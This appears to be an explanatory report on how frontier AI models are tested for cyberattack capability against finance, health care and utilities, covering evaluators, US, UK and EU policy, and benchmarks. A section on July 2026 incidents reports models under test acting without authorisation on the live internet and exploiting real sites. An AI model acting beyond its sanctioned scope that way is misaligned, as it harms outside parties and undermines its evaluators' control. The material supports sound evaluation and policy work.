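# Testing frontier AI models for misuse against banks, hospitals and critical infrastructure

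## What does it mean to test an AI model for risk to a sector?

Testing an AI model for misuse against a sector means finding out, usually before release, how much the model would help someone attack the organisations in that sector. Someone at the developer or in a government institute has to judge whether an attacker could use the model to stop payments, close a hospital or cut off a town's water. Most of the tests behind that judgement are hacking tests, in which a tester connects the model to a simulated computer network and records how far it gets. Much of the difficulty lies in working out whether a model that breaks into a simulated office network could also get into a bank, and whether the bank's customers would notice if it did.

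### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Last year's frontier model is usually not one today, although attackers can still use it. Some authorities define the term differently. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) counts only general-purpose models "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". That definition suits a financial supervisor, but nobody knows whether a model meets it until someone has tested the model.

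Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses a model to cause. Models can also do damage that nobody asked for. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had led to models acting without authorisation against outside systems. AISI's incident arose from a fairly routine exercise that compared two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. Such incidents are some evidence of what the models can do, but they are not misuse because no attacker was involved.

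A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers usually run it with the model's safeguards switched off. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that developers add to stop users from getting harmful help. They can fail or people can bypass them, so testers want to know what the model could do without them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that developers sometimes give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, versions with reduced safeguards for these tests.

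Results obtained with safeguards disabled do not reflect how a model performs in public deployment, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns in its account of two OpenAI models breaking into the institute's hardest simulated network. Safeguards need a separate test. AISI ran one for an earlier OpenAI model alongside the capability tests, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes.

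Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it. Measuring it requires knowing both, and a capability test measures only what can be done with the model. If a model can break into a simulated network unaided, the uplift for a novice who could never have managed it is the whole break-in. For an experienced criminal gang that could have done the same in a few days, the uplift is a few days' wages and the chance to attack more targets at once. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take a human about 20 hours. For skilled attackers, at least, that estimate is a rough substitute for measuring what they could do without the model.

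Information technology (IT) means the computers that store and process information, and operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. A bank runs almost entirely on IT. A water company has both an office network and the OT that controls its pumps, and an attacker who gets into the office network does not necessarily have access to the pumps.

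*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, uses "critical infrastructure" to mean systems that people rely on so heavily that disrupting them would do serious harm to the economy, to national security, to people's safety or to basic services. Health care, finance, energy, water, transport and communications all count. Because the term covers banks and hospitals too, "utilities" is a handier word for power and water companies.

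### Three activities that share a name

People in this field use the word "testing" for three different jobs, and it is easy to take one for another.

When AISI, CAISI or a developer tests a model, they test it as a tool for attack, to find out what someone with bad intentions could do with it. No bank or hospital has to take part.

When a financial regulator runs a security test, it tests the bank itself. The standard British example is CBEST, which regulators have used since 2014 to find weaknesses in important firms and get them fixed, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Testers imitate real attackers, and the problems they find are often mundane. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* highlights weak identity controls and weak patch management, meaning that firms are slow or careless about installing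 security fixes. These banks are among the most heavily regulated in the world, and finding their gaps does not require an AI model.

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (November 2026) reports that the Bank of England will include frontier AI in the scenario for its 2027 operational resilience exercise. The exercise will examine how firms and the wider sector respond and restore their services. It will not score a model, although the headline could lead readers to confuse a test of the sector with a test of AI. Business Quarter also reports that 88% of financial firms responding to a survey expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risk over the following two years. This is a useful measure of firms' expectations, but it does not measure a model either.

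Testing can also cover AI products that an institution wants to use itself. If a hospital buys an AI system to sort patients, or a grid operator installs an assistant in its control room, someone should check that it is reliable and that outsiders cannot corrupt it. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted a plan for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure that stresses predictable behaviour and safe failure. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an electricity operator's AI assistant draws on a source that an adversary has tampered with. The assistant recommends something unsafe but plausible, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Here the attacker exploits the operator's AI and may not have used any AI themselves.

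Much official writing on "AI risk to critical infrastructure" is about the AI products that operators use. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* describes a 2023 US order that directed the agencies responsible for each sector to assess risks from the use of AI in critical infrastructure. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* covers December 2025 guidance on integrating AI safely into operational technology (OT), issued by the US cyber defence agency CISA and its partners in six allied nations. SecureWorld complains that CAISI's work is largely focused on IT, but its example is also an AI product in use, a manipulated agent running a physical network. These concerns are reasonable, but they do little to answer whether attackers could misuse a model against a sector.

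The relevant test for misuse is the test of the model. Tests of institutions become relevant when they supply something the laboratory lacks, mainly knowledge of real defences.

### Why finance, health care and utilities

An attacker with a capable model could target any company, but governments repeatedly focus on banks, hospitals and utilities. Financial authorities have explained the reasons in the most detail, and most of those reasons also apply to hospitals and utilities.

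One source of risk is old systems. The ESRB points to legacy software whose designers often did not have security in mind, and which is hard to improve now. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blamed "tech on the cheap" in its November 2026 notice *Cyber chief*. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, said the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find long-tolerated flaws at scale. But the article also reports that, although vendors were fixing far more flaws than before, experts had not observed a matching rise in attacks that exploit them.

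Fixing an old flaw means changing a system that people are using, and these sectors can't easily switch their systems off. By custom, someone who discovers a serious flaw often gives the software's maker up to 90 days to prepare a fix before making the flaw public. Attackers then needed more time to turn the published flaw into a working attack. The ESRB writes that frontier models can reportedly compress the whole sequence into less than a day. A bank then has to choose between installing a fix quickly, at the risk of breaking something, and testing it properly while the flaw stays open to attack. One faulty update, from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion by estimates the ESRB cites. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, says hospitals and utilities are also racing to patch flaws.

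Shared suppliers increase the risk to a sector. Competing banks rent from the same cloud companies and run much of the same software. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that a disruption at one provider can cascade across firms and countries. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors such risks, told institutions in August 2026 to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", as Martin reported. This is a problem for testers because the size of the harm depends only loosely on the skill of the attack. A simple break-in at a widely used supplier could do more damage than a sophisticated one at an isolated firm.

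Many of the operators are small. Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, writes that community banks, rural health providers and mid-sized utilities face the same adversaries "with a fraction of the staff and capital". Some of the cost of defence is fixed, as the ESRB observes. A small bank needs licences, specialists and someone to deal with the regulator, much as a large one does. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the US executive order of June 2026, names "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" among the operators to receive help with defensive tools.

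A test for a sector has to look past the break-in to what happens to everyone else when the service stops, because that is how banks, hospitals and critical infrastructure differ from other businesses. Plenty of those businesses, perhaps including supermarket chains, also have old computers and nobody in charge of security. The ESRB is alarmed about the attackers' advantage in the short to medium term, but it expects the defensive uses of these models to outweigh the offensive ones over the longer term.

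### The four parts of a sector test

A full test for one sector would need a threat scenario, a measure of capability, an account of the sector's defences and dependencies, and a threshold. Public tests cover capability far better than the other three.

The scenario specifies who is attacking, what they want, what resources they start with and what they target. Testers need it early because it determines which abilities are worth measuring. A gang seeking a ransom and a state trying to cut off electricity need different things from a model. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has published three scenarios for finance. In the mildest, organised criminals and state-affiliated groups seeking profit attack smaller banks, other financial firms and crypto companies, and the damage stays local. The ESRB offers all three scenarios as aids to discussion and does not assign them likelihoods.

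Testers measure capability mainly with two kinds of test. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise that the model solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network where a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. Testers can compare scores on both across models, and the scores have risen quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network.

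AISI stated large caveats at the time. Its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI's December range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, but two OpenAI models still solved it in every completed run. It is debatable how much comfort a bank should take from the April caveats. CBEST testers keep finding that real banks lack basic security measures, so a weakly defended range may resemble some real networks, but that doesn't mean it resembles a payment system.

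The ESRB's paper describes scenarios involving banks and crypto firms, but its figures for what models can do come from The Last Ones, AISI's test of an attack on a generic company network. Models from late 2025 completed 34% of that attack on average, and the latest ones could complete every step. The paper includes no measurement that connects these results to attacks on financial firms. The April tests provided even less evidence about OT. Mythos Preview failed AISI's industrial range, but it got stuck in the IT sections, so the failure revealed little about whether it could attack OT.

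An account of defences and dependencies would cover what affects whether a break-in leads to harm, including whether staff would notice it, whether they could isolate the intruder or fall back on paper, and who else would stop working in the meantime. A cyber range with no defenders and no customers leaves out nearly all of this. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, acknowledges that evaluation in synthetic environments "gives a limited understanding of real-world use".

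For defensive purposes, the officials in that study used frontier models to look for weaknesses in nine government organisations' real public code. They got 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model usage. Teams already knew about some of the weaknesses and had covered them with other controls. A model can therefore find a real flaw from which an attacker might gain very little. A sector test needs to identify such cases, and a simulated network is unlikely to reveal them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a similar imbalance in safety policies, which concentrate on capability evaluations and release decisions and neglect the capacity to respond when prevention fails.

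A threshold is the level of measured capability or estimated risk at which a developer or government treats a model differently, for instance by limiting who may use it. A test score is enough to set a threshold on capability, but setting one on risk requires an estimate of how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Nobody can make that estimate without the scenario and the account of defences. According to HSToday, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance to the sectors had not yet fully addressed how likely an attack involving AI is or how much damage it could do. The White House order of June 2026 instead asks for a threshold based on cyber capability, and classifies the benchmarking behind it.

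## Who runs the tests, and with what powers?

In the United States and Britain, government testers get access to frontier models before release by agreement with the developers. In the European Union, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026. Developers everywhere also do a great deal of testing themselves. The US government has added to its testing arrangements repeatedly since 2024 and has kept the latest part secret.

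### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI has no power to make a company hand over a model, so it works through agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements provide for testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

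Models with reduced safeguards, which CAISI often receives, are a lot for a voluntary scheme to obtain, since no ordinary customer could get them.

CAISI can also draw on other agencies through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST describes it as a group of experts from across government who give feedback on evaluations, and says that evaluators from other agencies may also take part in the tests. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead describes TRAINS as the body that evaluates the models. NIST's account is probably more accurate, since CAISI convenes the group. The article lists the taskforce's members, which include the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health.

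TRAINS includes people who know about power grids. The National Institutes of Health is also a member, but it is a medical research agency, and that expertise doesn't extend to keeping a hospital's computers running. The Treasury, the department that works most closely with banks, is not a member.

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, is an example of what it publishes. According to the same article, CAISI compared the model with others on nine public benchmarks covering cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, and on an internal test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in a different programming language. It then ranked the models on their combined results. This is a reasonable way to compare the general ability of Chinese and American models. It would not help a hospital's head of security much, because cybersecurity is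 only one part of the ranking and none of the subjects is specific to a sector such as healthcare.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

A month after those agreements, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a second channel between industry and government, led by the security agencies. The order gave the Treasury, CISA and the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) 60 days to build it, and required them to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, thus became an adviser on the new process, although in May it had described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact for testing.

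The agencies had to develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They also had to create a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model under development met that description.

The director of the NSA makes the decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. It isn't completely clear whether that decision is the threshold, the verdict on each model, or both, because the sentence granting the power refers to "such a determination" and comes straight after a clause about setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the phrase as covering both. Under any of these readings, the Treasury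 helps to build the benchmark but is not listed among the officials whom the NSA director must consult.

If a model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The order also lets the government help choose those partners. Developers sometimes give a new model to selected security teams and infrastructure operators well before the public gets it, and under the order's wording the government gets access before they do. News reports have tended to simplify this timing. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes vetting for up to 30 days before public release.

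Under a clause in the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but the government keeps its powers under other laws, and the administration soon began restricting releases anyway.

O'Brien reports that the Commerce Department "effectively banned" Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model in mid-June. Anthropic had just unveiled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and took both offline to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5. On the same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI objected that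 such a process should not become "the long-term default". Developers deciding whether to join the voluntary framework would have had these events in mind.

### What became of the framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials previewed the framework to Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers the next day. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on September 10.

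The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. He lists several unresolved questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question clearly matters to Britain. In December, AISI published results from testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards off, so the framework can't have shut the institute out altogether.

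In September, six companies signed a separate White House accord that committed them to stronger internal controls and independent audits. Trump described the accord as "morally binding," but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it.

Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It is supposed to consult operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In December the task force agreed dates with the six signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team to monitor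 model safety and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by the end of January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own controls may never run a model against a simulated network, let alone one that resembles a bank's.

### The bills in Congress

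Congress could replace all this with a law but has not passed one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus in September, with Trump still opposed to regulation. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found none that had reached the House floor.

By December 4 there were three serious bills on frontier AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their main differences concern who does the testing and whether a developer needs permission:

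- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

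Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal, and it is the only one with support from both parties. Its weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. They also say that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a change from the summer, when the original FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic has also circulated a draft, which Hashim argues could make it legally harder than it is now to stop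 a dangerous release (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

### Britain and the European Union

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and like CAISI it relies on developers' cooperation. No British statute obliges a company to submit a model to it. Instead of legal power, it has technical staff, its own simulated networks and a habit of publishing its findings.

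The NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, on defending their networks. AISI can find out what a model can do, and the NCSC knows more about how real organisations get attacked and how well they cope. Combining what both know would help provide the account of sector defences that public tests mostly lack. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far the two bodies do this in private, because AISI publishes test results while the NCSC mostly publishes advice.

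The European Commission has the legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and require access to a model for evaluation, which it can carry out itself or assign to independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

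The Act also requires developers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate their models and report serious incidents. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

None of this requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The Commission evaluates a model when the documents it has received are not enough, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably has less power over an unreleased model than over one already on sale in Europe. CAISI has no power to compel anyone, but it has tested unreleased models because their developers let it.

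Legal power has not yet made the EU the main source of public evidence about models either. Even the ESRB relied on AISI's figures.

### What developers test, and what outsiders add

A developer has far more access to its model than any outside body. It can test the model during training and after every change, and can examine versions that nobody else will ever see. It typically measures whether the model has reached a level of capability that the company's own policy treats as dangerous, then checks whether the safeguards hold.

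The company that runs the tests also wants to release the product. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about model security months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, and that the concerns went unheeded. The newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing.

Outside evaluators bring tests that the developer did not design and that its staff have not spent months working with. Some are private contractors, such as the security company Irregular, which runs capture-the-flag tests on OpenAI's models. Such a company's independence is open to question when it relies on the developer for access to the model it is judging.

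Government evaluators can put several companies' models through the same exercise, as AISI did with seven models in July. They can also test in classified settings, which the May agreements provide for, and so could use intelligence about real attackers that a private company generally can't. But an outside evaluator usually has the model for a limited period, and a failure in a short test is weaker evidence than a success because the model may have needed more time.

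The bodies compare as follows.

| Body | Legal power | Access to the model | Sector expertise | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None to compel testing | By agreement, before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Energy and health research agencies, through TRAINS | Some reports, such as the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| NSA, Treasury and CISA | None to compel testing under the June order | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to other partners | Finance through the Treasury, infrastructure defence through CISA | Neither the framework nor its metrics |
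| AISI | None to compel testing | By agreement, often with safeguards off | Through the NCSC | Test results, with their limitations, and an incident report |
| European Commission | Can demand information and access, restrict a model and impose fines | By right, mainly once a model is on the market | Outside experts whom it can appoint | The AI Act treats the documents it collects as confidential |
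| Developers | Decide on release, within the law | Complete and continuous | Whatever they hire or borrow from partners | What they choose, subject to legal duties |

The "sector expertise" column is the weakest. It records which specialists a body could call on, but there is little public evidence that any of these specialists has designed a test around a bank's payment system or a hospital's wards. The American arrangements also divide the specialists awkwardly. The Treasury takes part in the NSA-led process, while the Department of Energy is part of CAISI's taskforce but is not named in the order's section on frontier models.

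### Tests that reached real people and companies

In July 2026, both government and private testers were surprised when models they were testing acted against people and organisations unconnected to the tests.

*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28. AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs of one exercise. It counted 19 such actions and traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It believes no real harm resulted, but it could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

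AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as was its normal practice, and had switched off the filters that would block malicious activity, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. The models had therefore not broken out of a sealed environment. AISI conceded that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but it had not expected anything so severe.

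A day later, in a similar incident at Irregular, a configuration error gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet during a capture-the-flag test, and they exploited a real site as though it were part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI that other developers' models had been involved in related incidents in the same environment. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed incidents from their own testing, and OpenAI now faces a class action over the one at Hugging Face. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that it is no defence that a model acted autonomously.

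AISI identified three causes. Nobody had told the agents specifically not to use the internet in this way, the monitoring was not built to watch a test as it ran, and the tasks were close to impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards more inventive methods. The institute now wants evaluators to justify internet access case by case, watch tests live, block anything out of scope, and design each test on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. Irregular added safeguards to its environment. OpenAI said it would review how outsiders test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough".

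These changes seem clearly right, but they make it harder to measure what a model could do in a real attack. Real attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it, under a monitor that cuts off anything unexpected, may score lower than it would in a criminal's hands. Testers can recover some of the difference by building a larger and more convincing simulated world, which takes money and time.

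A body that used its powers to run hospital or bank tests on live systems would be accepting the risk of similar incidents on behalf of patients and customers. That is a good reason to keep such tests in simulation, even though knowledge of real defences is most limited there.

### Should testing be voluntary, and should it be secret?

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it produced results while Congress was still debating. CAISI completed its 40-odd evaluations without a statute, and developers handed over models with the safeguards off, which they might have fought in court if the law had required it. Agreements are also quicker to change than laws, and models improve every few months, so a test set by statute could easily be out of date before it took effect. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* adds the commercial argument that compulsory testing would slow American developers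 relative to foreign ones and could help them stifle open-source competitors through regulation.

One objection is that developers can decline to take part, though this has mattered less than one might expect because the largest American developers have signed up. A more serious objection is that the American system no longer looks very voluntary. Since June, a company that receives a request from the administration has had reason to expect unwelcome consequences if it refuses. It gets the delay and the government-approved customer list that one would expect from licensing, but without published criteria to meet or an established route of appeal. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were calling the approach "ad-hoc" by August. Some critics want to go further than licensing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball,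 told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

Whether tests are compulsory or voluntary, a government could run them in public or in secret. There are decent reasons to classify some of the work. Detailed results could show criminals which model to use and for what. If the test questions were public, developers could train on them, perhaps unintentionally, making the scores meaningless. The NSA could also hardly publish a test based on intelligence about foreign hackers.

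These are reasons for the government to withhold the contents of a test, but not the rules for taking part or the date the process starts. AISI's reports show that a testing body can describe the purpose of an exercise, its defences and how often the models succeeded without explaining how to carry out an attack. Under the American process, a bank or a water company can't tell whether the test included a network like its own.

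The Federation of American Scientists is mainly concerned that, if the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, nobody outside will have the information to notice a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, as independent assessors. These centres already work with the agencies concerned and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal officials with security clearance would still take the final decision. The Federation admits that the extra step would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and staff. The proposal would improve on the present arrangement, but hospitals and utilities would still not know what had been checked unless the assessors were allowed to publish something about it.

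## How is a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks measured?

Testers mostly measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by setting it a hacking exercise and counting how often it succeeds. Some exercises are written quizzes that take almost no effort to mark, and others are simulated company networks that take months to build. AISI has tested models since 2023. It began by questioning them in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks and later to cyber ranges, because its tests kept becoming too easy for the models.

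### Knowledge questions

In a quiz, the tester asks the model about computer security and records the share of questions it gets right. An expert can write the questions quickly and a program can mark them, so a quiz takes less work than any other test.

Question-and-answer tests are good for ruling models out, because a model that doesn't know what a firewall is won't be able to break into a bank. A high score is much less informative. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind AISI's first cyber ranges, argues that these tests don't capture whether a model can act alone over many steps, keep track of what has already happened and recover from errors, as a real operation requires.

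Quizzes might be more informative about misuse in which a person does the hacking and only asks the model for advice. Even then, it would be better to test whether people hack more successfully with the model's advice than without it.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to reach hidden text, called the flag. The flag is the same every time, so a program can check the answer and no one has to judge partial credit.

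Writing the tasks takes most of the effort. Public hacking competitions supply plenty of them, but the solutions are often online, and a model may have been trained on them. To avoid this, AISI (2024) had experts write ten private tasks. Its suite has since grown to at least 71 tasks at four levels of difficulty. A human would need about ten years' experience for the hardest level, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

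No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at these tasks. It had five attempts at each task and could use up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. gentic.news reports that in a later AISI comparison, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. A change in the set of tasks, or ordinary variation between runs, could explain Mythos Preview's drop from 73%. The three-point gap between the two models is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is more capable.

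Scoring rules matter far more than gaps of that size. AISI reports how often a model succeeds on a single try. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains in an appendix that OpenAI's own capture-the-flag score counts a task as solved if the model gets the flag at least once in 12 tries. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each try, AISI's rule would give it 20%, while OpenAI's would give it 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. The 93% is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the 20% is closer to the truth against a bank that locks everything down after the first failure. Scores under the two rules are therefore not comparable.

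The main things these tasks leave out are the length and messiness of a real attack, since each one tests a particular skill in isolation. The model also starts with the information that a weakness exists and that there is a prize for finding it, which a real attacker may not have.

### Flaws in real software

Some tests use flaws found in real programs. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes between two abilities that people often confuse, finding a flaw and developing an exploit. Exploit development means working out how to use a known flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. An attacker needs both abilities, but most of the benchmarks measure only exploit development.

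In CyberGym, the model gets descriptions of 1,507 past flaws and must make each program crash. A crash counts only if it does not also happen in the repaired version, which is a check that the model hit the right flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in one component of a web browser and awards up to 16 points for how much control the model gains. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives no partial credit.

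The software and the flaws already exist, so most of the work is making sure that each item is fair. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the full takeover that the test requires, at least in its default setting, so a perfect hacker would score about 65%.

Benchmarks of this kind also become less useful as they age. OpenAI announced at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that launch, reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The recent flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned something about the old ones in training. If the 65% ceiling applies to OpenAI's ExploitGym run, 42.4% is about two thirds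 of the highest possible score.

Scoring a model's ability to find flaws is harder. Testers know the answer when a flaw is old or planted, but nobody knows how many flaws remain in real software, so testers can count what the model found but not what it missed. They therefore rely partly on individual finds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database system and exploited it, including in the latest version. That is a serious result, but a single find doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

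Planted flaws are a poor substitute. The consulting firm Booz Allen tried both kinds, as The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes. Nearly every model did about as well as possible on a planted flaw. On a genuine one in a large piece of production software, nine frontier models all scored zero. (Confusingly, the firm also wrote that Anthropic's Mythos understood the genuine flaw well enough to exploit it, so the zero may partly reflect the scoring.)

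The security company XBOW had ten experts try out Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. Its performance fell more when it lost access to a running copy of the software than when it lost the source code, because many flaws come from how an organisation configures a system or connects it to others. Those flaws are specific to each organisation, so a benchmark built from public code can't contain the ones in a particular hospital or bank.

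### Cyber ranges and The Last Ones

A cyber range tests a model's skills together, in a whole attack on a simulated network. The model gets a starting point and a goal, and has to plan the attack, carry it out and fix it when something fails, all without help. AISI built its first ranges with SpecterOps, a security company that now sells them to other testers. The company's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, offers dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones, so a tester could presumably order a range modelled on a regional hospital.

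The best-known range is The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI measures how many steps a model completes and whether it reaches the end. AISI reported that, in April 2026, Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Step counts are useful because they measure progress even before any model can complete the whole attack. They also show how close failed attempts came. The ten attempts averaged 22 of 32 steps. Three completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18, which is more than halfway. It is hard to say how useful 18 steps would be to a criminal, though, because some steps matter more than others. By then, an intruder might have the customer records or nothing at all.

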